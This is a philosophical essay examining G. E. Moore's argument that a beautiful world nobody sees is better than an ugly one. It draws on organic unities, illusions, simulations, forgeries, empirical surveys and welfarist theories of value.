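If a thing is beautiful only when people actually respond to it in the right way, Moore's world is not beautiful, and his argument rests on a false premise. But if a thing is beautiful when people would respond to it in that way if they perceived it, his world can be very beautiful, just as a sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Moore says not only that nobody lives in his world but that nobody ever could, but the sugar would be soluble even if nobody could ever open the jar.

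Some of these accounts allow for unseen beauty but make it harder to see why it should matter. Doran suggests that a beautiful object might keep its disposition to please after every living thing had gone, but that the value of that disposition "would evaporate". Similarly, a joke that nobody will ever hear may be funny without doing anyone any good.

Moore denied that beauty is just a matter of effects on our feelings, but his own definition also ties it to minds. Later in *Principia*, he defined the beautiful as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". By this definition, the unseen world is beautiful because it would be good for someone to admire it, but it doesn't follow that the world is good when nobody admires it.

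Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, points out that the definition also makes Moore's claim that it is good to contemplate beauty nearly a tautology, since it then means that it is good to contemplate what it is good to contemplate. Skelton suggests that Moore could avoid this by saying that a thing is beautiful if contemplating it appears good. But things can appear good only to someone, so this change would make beauty depend even more on minds.

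W. D. Ross shared many of Moore's views but not this one. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he claimed that any imaginable universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. He thought that beauty was a power to produce aesthetic enjoyment in people, and that the value lay in the enjoyment.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis went further towards explaining why Moore's view is tempting. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he argued that only experiences are good in themselves, but he distinguished two ways an object can contribute to a good experience. A van that delivers a painting has instrumental value, because it helps bring about something else people will enjoy. The painting has what Lewis called inherent value, because people enjoy the painting itself when they look at it. Inherent value is a potential for good experience, so the painting keeps this value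 while locked in a vault.

Lewis's distinction explains why it seems wrong to call a beautiful thing a mere means, and why its value seems to be in the object, without implying that unseen beauty makes a world better. In his terms, B has more inherent value than A, but neither has any value in itself. I find this more convincing than Moore's explanation because it accounts for most of what attracts people to B.

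### Whether a preference shows a value

Some readers will still prefer the beautiful world after replacing the filth with gravel and imagining both worlds without themselves in them. They may be right that it is better, but the preference alone doesn't show this, because people can prefer something without believing that it makes the world better. For example, a tenant might straighten the pictures on her walls the day before the building is demolished.

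Moore relied on intuition to judge what is good in itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not think intuition infallible. Here other careful people had the opposite intuition. Ross considered a world without minds and found nothing good in it. Sidgwick, in a later passage that Moore quotes in *Hedonism*, reported that when we consider such things in "a cool hour" we can justify their importance only by the happiness they bring. None of them could point to anything the others had overlooked. We can use the isolation test to decide where to look for value, but not to settle a disagreement about what is there.

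Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has given several reasons to take unseen beauty seriously anyway. He begins with a milder version of Moore's test. If it required no sacrifice, he would prefer that a beautiful, ornate and complex planet exist rather than a dull and simple one, even if nobody could ever see or visit it. He calls this a weak preference and admits that his brain may be bad at imagining something he has no chance of encountering. His example is better than Moore's because it doesn't involve filth, although someone could prefer his planet for its complexity rather than its beauty.

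He also points out that some people say they value beauty for its own sake. Human values are so varied and messy that some of these people are probably right about themselves. He thinks he should care about unseen beauty for their sake, out of altruism and a willingness to cooperate, even if he doesn't share the preference. But this reason applies only if some people want the beauty. It could support making a distant planet beautiful to please them, but it doesn't support B in a universe where nobody has ever wanted anything.

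Bensinger next argues by analogy. We can value a stranger's happiness without feeling it or even knowing about it, so what we value is not limited to our own experiences. He finds it hard to say why it should be limited to experiences at all. I think the analogy fails on the important point, because the stranger feels the happiness, whereas nobody feels anything in World B.

His last reason concerns consciousness. If consciousness turns out to be vague, or an illusion, it would be strange if our values applied to exactly the states that count as conscious and to nothing else. This is a serious point for anyone who accepts such a theory. But it would leave us unsure where the boundary lies, and on most views a canyon is nowhere near it.

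Bensinger also warns against a mistake that defenders of Sidgwick might make. Even if our ancestors liked green valleys because such places had food and water, it doesn't follow that nobody need care about green valleys once food and water are easy to get. People often come to value for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. He is right, and this shows that a love of unseen beauty could be sincere and stable. If the good is simply what people value on reflection, that might be enough to make unseen beauty good. But Moore thought the beautiful world would be better whatever anyone valued.

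Bensinger considers all this extremely speculative. He wouldn't want a civilisation to commit to any of it. He only wants to keep the possibility in mind until people can investigate it better.

### The last man

The best-known successor to Moore's two worlds comes from the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later changed his name to Sylvan. In 1973 he described a last man, the only survivor of the world system's collapse, who kills every animal and plant he can find, perhaps painlessly. Routley was attacking the principle that people may do as they wish as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man seems to satisfy this principle because there are no other people left to harm, so if he still acts wrongly, the principle is false.

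Routley's case improves on Moore's in some ways. It involves an act someone could almost perform rather than a choice between universes, and it doesn't include a heap of filth. It also concerns beauty, since Routley complains that people who behaved this way would soon leave the world "an ugly and largely wrecked place".

But we can learn little about beauty from this case because it involves so much else. Many animals can suffer, and even those that die painlessly lose the rest of their lives. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* points out that the animal rights movement has changed ethics a great deal since Routley wrote, and that modern theories can condemn the last man quite easily. Most of us believe that plants don't feel anything, but things can go well or badly for them, and some philosophers think that this gives them a weak moral claim. The man's character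 also matters, since we think badly of someone who spends his last days smashing things, whatever they are worth.

Some defenders of natural beauty have tried to appeal to plants' interests. Doran describes how they turned from the beauty of colour and shape to the beauty of things that work well. One pitcher plant has a wide, curved back wall that reflects the calls of bats. The bats come to roost inside it, and their droppings supply the nitrogen it needs to grow. Once we understand this, the plant's odd shape may strike us as beautiful, and we also learn what is good for the plant. But then our reason to protect the plant comes from its interests, and its beauty only helps us notice them. The same reasoning gives us no reason to protect a waterfall, because a waterfall has no interests.

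Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, argues that the last man case faces a dilemma, one side of which arises if the man is too much a part of humanity. This is a difficulty because he can see the world he destroys, so it does not go unseen until he dies.

To test our intuitions about beauty alone, we need a case in which the last man destroys nothing living. Suppose he is on Mars and finds a cave of beautiful crystals, which he smashes with a hammer just before he dies. This still seems rather bad, but much less bad than killing the last elephants. Now suppose he dies without finding the cave, and a rockfall crushes the crystals a thousand years later. Hardly anyone will feel that something terrible has happened. The rockfall destroys exactly as much beauty as the hammer did, so most of what bothered us in the first case was the man's act rather than the loss of beauty.

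Toby Svoboda argues that we can never have evidence that nature has value of its own. *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism* (Pho and Thompson, 2023) replies that this leaves us uncertain at most, and that some natural things would have such value if anything did. The paper argues that this justifies attributing value to nature without relying on intuition. A similar argument might apply to unseen beauty. If there is even a small chance that B is better, and no chance that its beauty makes it worse, B is the sensible choice whenever it takes no extra resources. But almost everything takes some resources, and a small chance of a small value justifies using very few.

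### What ordinary people think

Philosophers often say their intuitions are widely shared, and experiments can check this. The studies described here come close to testing Moore's question, but each leaves out part of it.

In surveys, people readily say that nature matters for its own sake. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) reports two surveys in which 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% of adults across the United States said that wildlife has intrinsic value. But wild animals can feel, so someone who cares only about conscious beings could give the same answer. There is even less evidence about art, and Owe and colleagues knew of no empirical study of whether people value it for its own sake in the philosophers' sense. Arts researchers do use the phrase "intrinsic value", but they usually mean benefits such as pleasure and empathy, which a philosopher would count as reasons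 for valuing art as a means.

*The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (Bastian, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) came closer with five studies. In the first, 98 people rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things. The list paired things that people tend to value for their own sake with more useful or replaceable counterparts, such as an old forest with a new pine plantation, or a Picasso with a print of it. Participants also rated how much pain each thing would feel and how much its destruction would matter to other people, so the researchers could allow for these factors. From all five studies, the researchers conclude that people think it wrong to harm things that are beautiful, sacred, rare or old, and that usefulness and economic value cannot fully explain this.

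This is evidence that people don't treat beautiful things as mere tools. But people can visit the forest and look at the Picasso, so it is not evidence about unseen beauty. Many of the pairs, like the Picasso and its print, also differ more in age or history than in looks.

Researchers in Singapore used stories more like Routley's. They randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,508 people to one of two scenarios about the last human, and asked about moral duties to conserve nature. The belief that sentient beings have value of their own was the best predictor of a sense of duty. This suggests that concern for the animals explains much of people's response to last-man cases.

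Doran's second study also used a story like this, about a scientist whose forcefield protects him from a huge explosion on the other side of the world. Doran concludes that people who attribute feelings to a beautiful plant go on to give it moral standing. If so, even people who say it would be wrong to destroy an unseen flower may be thinking of it as something they could hurt.

Cova and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most did not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. IAI's *Beauty beyond the subjective and objective* puts the number at 2,392 and disputes the conclusion. The finding poses some difficulty for Moore, because someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste will find it odd to say that one empty world is simply better than another. But a person could think tastes differ and still want the universe to suit their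 own taste after they die.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe three lifeless planets, one beautiful, one plain and one foul, and make clear that nobody will ever perceive them. They could then ask participants which planet it would be better to have, and how much they would give up to get it. Including the plain planet would let researchers distinguish a love of beauty from a dislike of filth, and the amount participants would give up would show whether their preference does more than break ties.

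### Moore's change of mind

Moore's readers attacked his claim about the two worlds from the start, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the most contested in the book. Moore himself soon retreated from it. In section 113 of *Principia*, a little over a hundred pages later, he said that the mere existence of beauty has some value, but a negligible amount compared with the consciousness of beauty. Later in the same chapter, he allowed that it may have no value at all. His reply to Sidgwick requires only that the existence of beauty have some value, however small, so it survives the first concession but fails if there is no value at all.

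Moore reversed his position in his next book, *Ethics* (1912). He dropped the example of the two worlds, as Skelton notes, and held that nothing can be good in itself unless it contains "both some feeling and also some other form of consciousness". World B contains neither, so by this standard it is worth no more than World A.

Whether unseen beauty has little value or none could matter enormously in a very large future. Suppose one beautiful unseen planet is worth only a billionth of a good human life. The observable universe has at least 10²² stars. If machines built one such planet around each of them, the planets would be worth as much as ten trillion good lives. Moore thought we should always produce the greatest total good, so on these figures he would have to let billions of people die if building the planets required it.

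He could avoid this result by denying that small values add up in this way. His remark that some effects on conscious beings always matter more than mere beauty suggests that he would have wanted to. Or he could say that the value is zero, as he did in 1912, and I think he was right to change his mind. Without the filth and the imaginary spectator, only a faint preference remains. Lewis can explain that preference without giving unseen beauty any value of its own, and it is far too weak to weigh against anyone's life.

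Moore gave up much less than this may suggest, because in *Principia* he had most valued personal affection and people's enjoyment of beauty.

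## Beauty together with someone who appreciates it

In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore claims that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods we know. He adds that only these goods can justify any public or private duty, and that a society progresses only by having more of them. By that standard, a world devoted only to production makes no progress, however fast its economy grows.

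On this view, beauty has value only when someone appreciates it. A person who accepts this can think that World B, which is beautiful but empty, is no better than the drab World A, and still think that World E would lose a great deal if its beauty disappeared.

### What appreciation consists of

Moore held that the best kind of appreciation includes awareness of a thing's beautiful qualities, a fitting emotion towards them, and a true belief that the thing is real.

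A person can perceive a beautiful object without perceiving what is beautiful about it. In Moore's example, someone listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony might hear every note but miss the melodies and harmonies the notes form, and so hear nothing beautiful. Someone else might have all the feelings the symphony excites without hearing any of it, and Moore thinks those feelings would be worth very little.

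Awareness without emotion isn't enough either. Moore thinks different kinds of beauty call for different emotions, as a thunderstorm might call for awe and a teacup for something milder. He says an emotion fits a kind of beauty when the two together make a better whole than that beauty would with any other emotion.

Moore compares cases like these to show why belief matters. A walker admires a valley and rightly believes it is there. A reader imagines an equally lovely valley without believing or disbelieving in it. A traveller admires a third valley and believes it is there, but it is a mirage. All three are aware of beautiful qualities and respond to them fittingly, so Moore thinks all three enjoy something very good. But he ranks the walker first and the traveller last. The existence of a valley like the one the reader imagines would add nothing to the value of the reader's enjoyment.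 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Moore's best case a little differently, as one where the beauty exists and also causes the contemplation. This would exclude a dreamer who believed in a real valley only by luck.

Moore's account covers looking and listening but assigns no separate value to making things. A population that spent its days looking at mountains could do as well on this account as one full of composers. Moore even thought the world would improve if equally beautiful real things could replace the best pictures of things. *Intrinsic value* (2026), a university handout on Moore, calls this "an absurdly idiotic sentiment". The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, calls it naive because it implies that anyone who could see the water lilies at Giverny would have no reason to look at Monet's paintings of them.

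Moore seems to overlook that a painting is also a real thing. Its brushwork and colours have a beauty that the pond lacks, and a visitor who loves them loves something real, as the walker does and the reader does not.

### The principle of organic unities

Suppose that *x* has value *a* on its own, *y* has value *b* on its own, and a relation *R* joins them. The principle of organic unities holds that the resulting whole need not be worth *a* + *b*. Moore keeps the value of each part fixed and credits any difference to the whole itself, as a further value *c*. He calls *c* the value of the whole "as a whole", and he calls the total its value "on the whole":

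value on the whole = *a* + *b* + *c*

The extra value *c* can also be zero or negative.

In the case of beauty, *x* is someone's admiring contemplation of a painting, and *y* is the painting's existence. *R* holds when, as Moore requires, the painting really exists and the person admiring it knows that it does. For illustration, suppose the contemplation has a value of 2, the painting's existence has a value of 0, and the whole has a value, as a whole, of 8.

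| Situation | Contemplation (*a*) | Object (*b*) | Whole as a whole (*c*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gallery nobody visits | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Enjoyment of an imagined painting | 2 | none | none | 2 |
| Enjoyment of a real painting | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

If the painting had never existed and the visitor had only imagined it, the total would be 2 instead of 10. Four-fifths of the value therefore depends on an object that is worth nothing by itself. The painting is part of what is good, while the brush was only a means to it, so the painter could throw the brush away afterwards without losing any of the value.

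Moore might have wanted a higher figure than 2, since he thought even purely imaginative enjoyment was a great good. He also thought the 2 was the value of a smaller organic unity, because the awareness and the emotion each have little or no value alone. Hurka objects that the awareness and the emotion aren't separate parts. Delight in a valley has to be about the valley, so we can't separate the delight from awareness of the valley and value it alone. If he is right, the 2 is the value of a single state of mind, and the larger sum doesn't change.

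Under this principle, beauty could add value to World E even if World B, the empty gallery, is worth nothing. The same reasoning appears in a dispute about pleasure. Sidgwick argued that because a world without pleasure would have no value, pleasure must be the only thing good in itself. Moore replied that even if nothing has value without pleasure, other things might add value once pleasure is present. F. H. Bradley, an idealist philosopher of the generation before Moore, had already made this point.

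It also follows that nobody can plan a good future by scoring its contents one at a time. Suppose the pleasure of eating a bar of chocolate is worth 1 and the painting alone is worth 0. A planner who ranked them separately would choose the chocolate. Now add to each a person contemplating that same painting. The painting and a person who actually sees it are worth 10 together, while the pleasure of the chocolate and a person who only imagines the painting are worth 3.

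If a hundred people enjoy one painting, and each person's enjoyment counts for 10, the total is 1,000. A second gallery adds nothing until someone visits it. By this sum, a hundred people who all love the same song do as well as a hundred who each love a different one, though many will think the second group is better off. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that variety matters even within one person's experience. He argued that it is better to contemplate a beautiful painting and a beautiful piece of music than two paintings that are exactly alike, even if each painting is slightly better than the music.

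Moore could accept this by giving the more varied collection a further *c* of its own. But if we may add a *c* wherever we like the result, the principle will fit any opinion. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) suggests a sensible restriction: we should credit a whole with extra value only if its parts have some significant relation that could explain it. An attitude that suits its object meets this condition because it is a response the object merits.

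### Whether the parts change in value

Moore's version of the principle isn't the only one. Hurka gives the example of two states that are worth 5 each but 15 together. Moore would say that each is still worth 5 and that the whole adds another 5. On what Hurka calls the variability interpretation, the value of one state has instead risen from 5 to 10. Similarly, when someone sees the painting, we could say that the value of the contemplation has risen from 2 to 10, or that the value of the painting has risen from 0 to 8.

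Moore had to reject this because he held, in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature and so can't vary with its circumstances. A painting, for example, has the same intrinsic value whether the gallery is open or closed. Christine Korsgaard defends the rival view.

Hurka (1998) argues in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that the two versions can always give the same totals, but one may describe a case better than the other. People who believe in deserved punishment think it is good for a murderer to suffer. If the suffering itself became good, the right response would be simple pleasure, but even they should feel some regret. Moore's version avoids this by keeping the pain bad and finding the good in the whole. The other version seems to fit better when someone spends her life working to save Venice and the city survives after her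 death because of her efforts. It is natural to say that this makes her life better, and much less natural to say that the extra value belongs to an object made up of her life, a city and a causal relation between them.

Beauty seems closer to the Venice case. If a girl looks through a telescope at a real nebula, we may think her experience is better because the nebula is there. It is most natural to say that the value of her experience has risen from 2 to 10. Hardly anyone thinks that the nebula itself gets better when she finds it, or has much sense that the girl and the nebula together make up one large good.

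This choice affects what a welfarist can accept. If the full 10 belongs to the girl's experience, that value is in her life, and a welfarist may count it toward how well her life goes. On Moore's version, 8 of the 10 belongs to a whole that includes the nebula, which is not part of her life.

Philosophers still disagree about which version is correct in general. Dancy argues in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that parts do change their value, citing an essential link between values and reasons. Campbell Brown argues in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) that Moore's version preserves that link and avoids multiplying values needlessly.

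### Bad taste and cold perception

Suppose a man adores the hideous gnomes in his garden. *The Ideal* distinguishes two mistakes he might be making. He might believe the gnomes have beautiful qualities that they lack, perhaps because he is short-sighted and mistakes their crude faces for delicate ones. Moore calls this an error of judgement, and thinks the man still enjoys something very good. Or he might see the gnomes accurately and love their ugliness. Moore calls this an error of taste, and thinks it is usually a considerable evil. In the formula, *c* would then be negative and large enough to outweigh anything good in the man's delight.

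It is hard to believe that the world is worse because a pensioner loves his gnomes. Moore's verdict seems far more plausible for someone who finds a massacre beautiful, but in that case the cruelty explains what is wrong. A better view is that love of ugly things lacks the extra 8 but is otherwise harmless. Moore's view is also kinder in practice, because he thought that anything many people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality. He also thought that most disputes about taste arise because people attend to different features, so the pensioner may simply be responding to the gnomes' red hats.

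In the opposite case, a music examiner at the end of a long day hears precisely how a fugue fits together and knows that it is beautiful, but feels nothing. Moore would say that her state has little or no value. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that awareness of beauty has no value if it involves no pleasure at all.

Hurka thinks such views are too high-minded. He imagines that Picasso painted only for money and would happily have counted blades of grass for a better wage. Picasso's life would still be considerably better than if he had earned the same money counting grass. By the same reasoning, the examiner has something worth having, since following a fugue takes skill and understanding. But she still isn't enjoying the beauty, and she would miss that herself if every day were like this one. The same would be true of a machine that detected beauty and felt nothing.

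### Illusions

Moore's main argument for the importance of real objects is a thought experiment about a universe where one person spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company imaginable, but none of it exists. The illusion never ends, so he is never disappointed or harmed by acting on a mistake. Moore still thinks this universe would be greatly inferior to one where the scenery and the company were real, partly just because the person's beliefs are false.

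This comparison is a poor test of beauty because it involves friends as well as scenery. If the friends are unreal, the universe contains only one person, and the people he loves don't exist. Moore grants that the existence of an admirable person has great value and that this makes the comparison harder to judge. To test beauty alone, we should keep the friends real and change only the scenery. Suppose Ana and Ben both have real friends and love walking in the mountains. Ana's mountains are real, but Ben's are a flawless illusion, and he never finds out. Most people would probably prefer Ana's life, but it seems too much to say that Ben's walks have lost four-fifths of their worth, or even more if a false belief is worse than mere imagination. A reader who agrees that this is too much should use a figure above 2 for the contemplation and below 8 for *c*.

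Moore also assumes that the truth of a belief matters, rather than the belief itself. Hurka points out that this isn't always so. A man who enjoys what he takes to be someone's agony is no better if, unknown to him, the victim is acting. Perhaps admiration works the same way, and Ben loses nothing. But Hurka thinks Moore may have been right about admiration.

### Simulated landscapes

A simulation isn't necessarily an illusion. Someone who visits a digital valley through a headset, knowing it is digital, has no false beliefs about it. She is at least as well off as Moore's reader with the imagined valley. Whether she is as well off as the walker depends on whether the simulation contains anything both real and beautiful.

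Some kinds of beauty can clearly exist in digital form. A song stored as data is a real song when it plays, because a song is a pattern of sounds. An elegant game of chess is just as elegant on a screen, and a digital picture is as much a real picture as a Monet. Other beautiful qualities depend on what a thing is made of or where it came from. A climber may love a mountain partly because ice carved it over a million years, and a digital mountain lacks that quality, however good it looks.

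So a digital world can contain real songs, pictures and games, but no real mountains. If its inhabitants know that a mountain is digital and admire it for its shape and colours, they admire qualities it really has and can get the full 10. If they admire it for its great age, they are mistaken and no better off than Ben.

There are good reasons to call a shared digital valley an object rather than part of anyone's experience, even if it consists of electrical charges in a warehouse. It can stay the same while everyone is away, and if two visitors disagree about whether its stream has a bend, one of them can go back and check. Sceptics may reply that the valley is no more real than a dream, particularly if the people looking at it are digital as well, but a dream valley lasts only as long as the dream, and nobody else can walk into it.

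Moore thought a perfect world would have to include material things. Many idealist philosophers had imagined perfection as purely spiritual, and he answered that the goods we are surest of include the experience of colours, sounds and other material qualities. But he conceded that this shows only that we need the experience. If true belief adds no value, as some of his readers thought, then a material world needn't exist. A future of digital minds would then lose nothing, as far as beauty is concerned, if all its landscapes were imaginary.

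### Forgeries

Moore held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature, so two exactly similar things must have the same amount of it. He thought of beauty in the same way, so a perfect copy of a Vermeer is as beautiful as the original. A student who enjoys the copy, knowing it is a copy, has awareness, fitting emotion and a true belief in a real object, so on Moore's account her experience has the full value of 10. This suggests that a future civilisation could spread the value of its best pictures using very few resources.

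With a forgery, the visitor also falsely believes that Vermeer painted the picture. How much this matters depends on what she admires. If she loves only the light on the wall, her mistake isn't about what she loves. It matters more if she is marvelling at what Vermeer did with a brush in 1665, because that work isn't in front of her. Moore describes a similar case in which someone loves qualities exactly like a real person's, but not that person's own. He finds this less satisfactory than loving the very person who exists. He also says that knowing a thing is the very one we admire can add to the value of the whole.

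Moore can therefore prefer originals without saying that the original canvas is itself worth more than a copy. The extra value would belong to a larger whole that includes the viewer, the canvas and a true belief about who painted it. Those who think that Lincoln's pen has value because of its history can say more simply that the original is the better object. Unlike Moore, they can also say that it remains better when nobody is looking at it.

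### Whether the extra value counts something twice

Someone who enjoys a real waterfall feels pleasure and knows that the waterfall is there. Pleasure and knowledge both appear on most lists of good things. A sceptic may therefore suspect that the 8 is just the value of that pleasure and knowledge, and that anyone who lists them separately and then adds *c* has counted them twice.

Pleasure can't explain the 8, because a person who enjoys an imaginary waterfall may feel just as much pleasure. Knowledge is a better explanation. Moore denied that knowledge has much value by itself, but Hurka finds this unpersuasive. It seems better to know that a friend has deceived you than not to know, even though there is nothing beautiful to contemplate. If knowing about the waterfall were worth 8, the total would be a plain sum, and we wouldn't need an organic unity to explain it.

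Suppose a woman daydreams about a waterfall and knows from a leaflet that a real one, just as high and beautiful, exists in Norway. She has the pleasure and the knowledge, but she isn't enjoying the real waterfall. Most people who have travelled to see one will think she is missing something. A sceptic can answer that seeing a waterfall teaches us much more than a leaflet does. But she would still have a reason to go even if the leaflet were far more detailed.

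In his later paper, Hurka makes a subtler form of the objection. He discusses Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan, who suggest in different ways that an important good in life is enjoying things worth enjoying. Hurka first notes that the pleasure must be *in* the worthwhile thing. Someone who reads a poem without enjoying it, while enjoying a piece of chocolate, doesn't have the good these philosophers mean. The pleasure matters because it fits its object.

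But a fitting attitude seems good even when its object doesn't exist. If you are delighted because you think a friend succeeded, your delight is kind even if she failed. Aristotle took pleasure in what he wrongly thought was knowledge of the laws of motion, and Hurka sees no reason to call that pleasure worthless. He argues that once we give the fitting attitude its proper value, the attitude and its object together may be worth no more than the sum of their separate values.

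For the painting, this might mean 2 for the pleasure, 6 for its being a fitting response, and 2 for the knowledge that the painting exists. The total is still 10, but *c* is now 0. More importantly, the enjoyment of an *imagined* painting is now worth 8 instead of 2. If Moore is right, a future in which people have splendid imaginations but nothing beautiful to look at would lose most of the value of appreciation, whereas on Hurka's figures it would keep most of it.

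Hurka leaves open that a real object may add something more, and the principle remains in dispute. Michael Zimmerman casts doubt on it in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015), using pleasure in other people's misfortunes as his main example. Noah Lemos defends it in *A Defense of Organic Unities* (2015). The case of Ana and Ben suggests a figure between the two extremes, with real mountains worth having but not worth five times as much as imaginary ones.

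### Whether the definition of beauty is circular

Moore's definition of beauty makes it nearly a tautology that contemplating beauty is good. He also says that an emotion fits a kind of beauty when the two make a better whole than that beauty would make with any other emotion. His claim that it is good to respond to beautiful things with fitting emotions is therefore circular in two ways, since he defines both "beautiful" and "fitting" by the goodness of the result.

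Hurka thinks the claim has some content, because it implies that some goods consist in admiration. But it doesn't explain why admiring a sunset is good, because calling the sunset beautiful, in Moore's sense, only repeats that admiring it is good. Similarly, a doctor who defines a poison as something that harms people who swallow it can correctly call arsenic a poison, but that doesn't explain how arsenic harms them.

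Moore could drop the definition, since nothing in *a* + *b* + *c* depends on it. He could treat beauty as a basic quality that we recognise in sunsets and symphonies, and then claim separately that it is good to admire things that have it. This claim would be substantive, because it could be false. But he would have to give up his explanation of why goodness and beauty go together so reliably, which he thought would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

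Without his definition, Moore would also lose a defence against awkward examples, because he would have to look at the pensioner's gnomes and decide whether they are beautiful. The definition makes the gnomes beautiful if the pensioner's admiration of them is good in itself, so they can never be a counterexample.

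## Whether art matters only for the good it does to someone

A welfarist can agree with Moore that a good future needs beauty and people who enjoy it, but she thinks beauty makes that future better only by improving those people's lives. The strength of her case for preferring World E, which has beauty and appreciation, to World D, which has every good except those two, depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this.

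### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, applied this to art in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825). He held that push-pin, a children's game played with pins, is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. He thought push-pin even had some advantages, since anyone can play it and, unlike poetry, it never does harm.

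On Bentham's theory, E is better than D only by the amount of pleasure its people get from its songs and gardens. If longer holidays gave the people in D as much pleasure as the people in E, the two worlds would be equally good. Skelton points out a stranger result, that a primitive creature with only simple bodily pleasures would have a better life than a human being if it lived long enough. In the philosopher Roger Crisp's version, a soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live for as many millions of years as the soul likes, and if its life is long enough, Bentham's theory implies that the soul should choose it.

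John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity. He thought pleasures of the intellect and imagination were higher because people who know both kinds prefer them. On his view, E may be better than D however long the holidays are. Sidgwick objected that if pleasure is all that matters, one pleasure can be better than another only by being more pleasant. Anyone who prefers a less pleasant experience for its quality values something besides pleasure, and so is no longer a hedonist. When Sidgwick favoured the so-called higher pleasures, he argued that they gave more pleasure.

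Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The people in D don't want beauty, so its absence frustrates nobody. The people in E have some extra desires, which their world satisfies. But giving someone a craving for Belgian stamps and then a Belgian stamp hardly benefits them, so it is unclear that the people in E benefit either.

Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they knew all the facts and imagined them vividly. Perhaps the people in D would then want music. Bramble, in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, objects that this reverses the explanation. If we want to have read George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, it seems to be because we have seen how good reading it is for us, and our wanting to read it isn't what makes it good for us.

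Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often aesthetic experience. If aesthetic experience is on the list, E is better than D even when D has the holidays. A weakness of these theories is that they can imply that a man who finds every picture tedious would benefit from an afternoon in a gallery. Many defenders avoid this by requiring that he also enjoy the pictures.

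| Theory | Is E better than D? | And if D has longer holidays, to match E's pleasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham and Sidgwick | Yes | No, they are equal |
| Mill | Yes | Probably |
| Desire satisfaction | Only if it helps to gain new desires and satisfy them, or if D's people would want beauty on reflection | The same |
| An objective list with aesthetic experience | Yes | Yes |

So a welfarist can think that beauty adds something to a life that no amount of other pleasure can replace. We need harder cases than D and E to find out whether art matters in a way that she can't accept.

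### The argument for counting only lives

The welfarist's argument can be set out like this:

1. When art makes a world better, it nearly always makes somebody's life better too.
2. Everyone agrees that it is good for lives to go better.
3. The main evidence that art adds anything further is that people judge it to be good for its own sake.
4. People would make this judgement whether or not it was true. Art has reliably brought them pleasure, status and closer ties with their neighbours, and people come to love for its own sake whatever reliably brings them such things.
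5. So the judgement is not good evidence.
6. So we have no good reason to think that art improves a world except by improving lives.

Step 4 is a debunking argument, which explains a belief by causes unrelated to its truth. If you learn that you trust a brand of toothpaste only because of a jingle you heard as a child, you should trust it less. Skelton describes this kind of argument as the standard way to defend hedonism today, and thinks Sidgwick would probably have needed one.

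Sidgwick made a milder argument, that people praise knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. We admire research that cures diseases and doubt the value of research with no visible use, though we tolerate it because discoveries that seemed useless have sometimes turned out to be useful. Moore replied that this shows at most that good things and pleasant things tend to go together.

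The causes in step 4 are real. A choir can hold a village together, and many collectors buy paintings to impress other collectors. But the argument reaches only a modest conclusion, because a lack of good evidence for some further value doesn't show that there is none.

### Where a value came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has replied to a cruder form of this argument, which says that we must still want art only as a means because our love of it began as one. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky 2007) explains how natural selection could produce creatures that want things for their own sake. Genes spread only by leaving more copies, but no animal could work out which of its actions would leave the most. Animals instead evolved to enjoy things that usually led to offspring, such as sweet fruit, sex and reliable allies. People still want those things when they lead to no offspring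 at all, which is why we have contraception and chocolate and play recordings of Bach. Yudkowsky admits that our tastes for elegance and complexity came from the same process, but he doesn't think this counts against them.

Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) makes the separate point that an action can have a consequence that is not the only reason for it. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing a post, he will feel less pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the post. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the only result that counts. It isn't enough for happiness to be involved in every choice we make, or even for it to always be the most important result.

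These are good replies to the crude argument, and they fit Bensinger's point about our love of green valleys. But in step 4 the skeptic grants that people sincerely love art for its own sake, and questions whether their love is evidence that art really is good for its own sake. The reply to this depends on what value is. Yudkowsky is asking where he wants to steer the future, and he answers by consulting what he cares about. If things are good because we care about them on reflection, then a love of art needs no further evidence, wherever it came from. If the goodness of art is a fact independent of us, as Moore believed, we need some reason to think that evolution led us to it. Skelton expects that Moore would have been more confident of his intuition than of any argument meant to debunk it.

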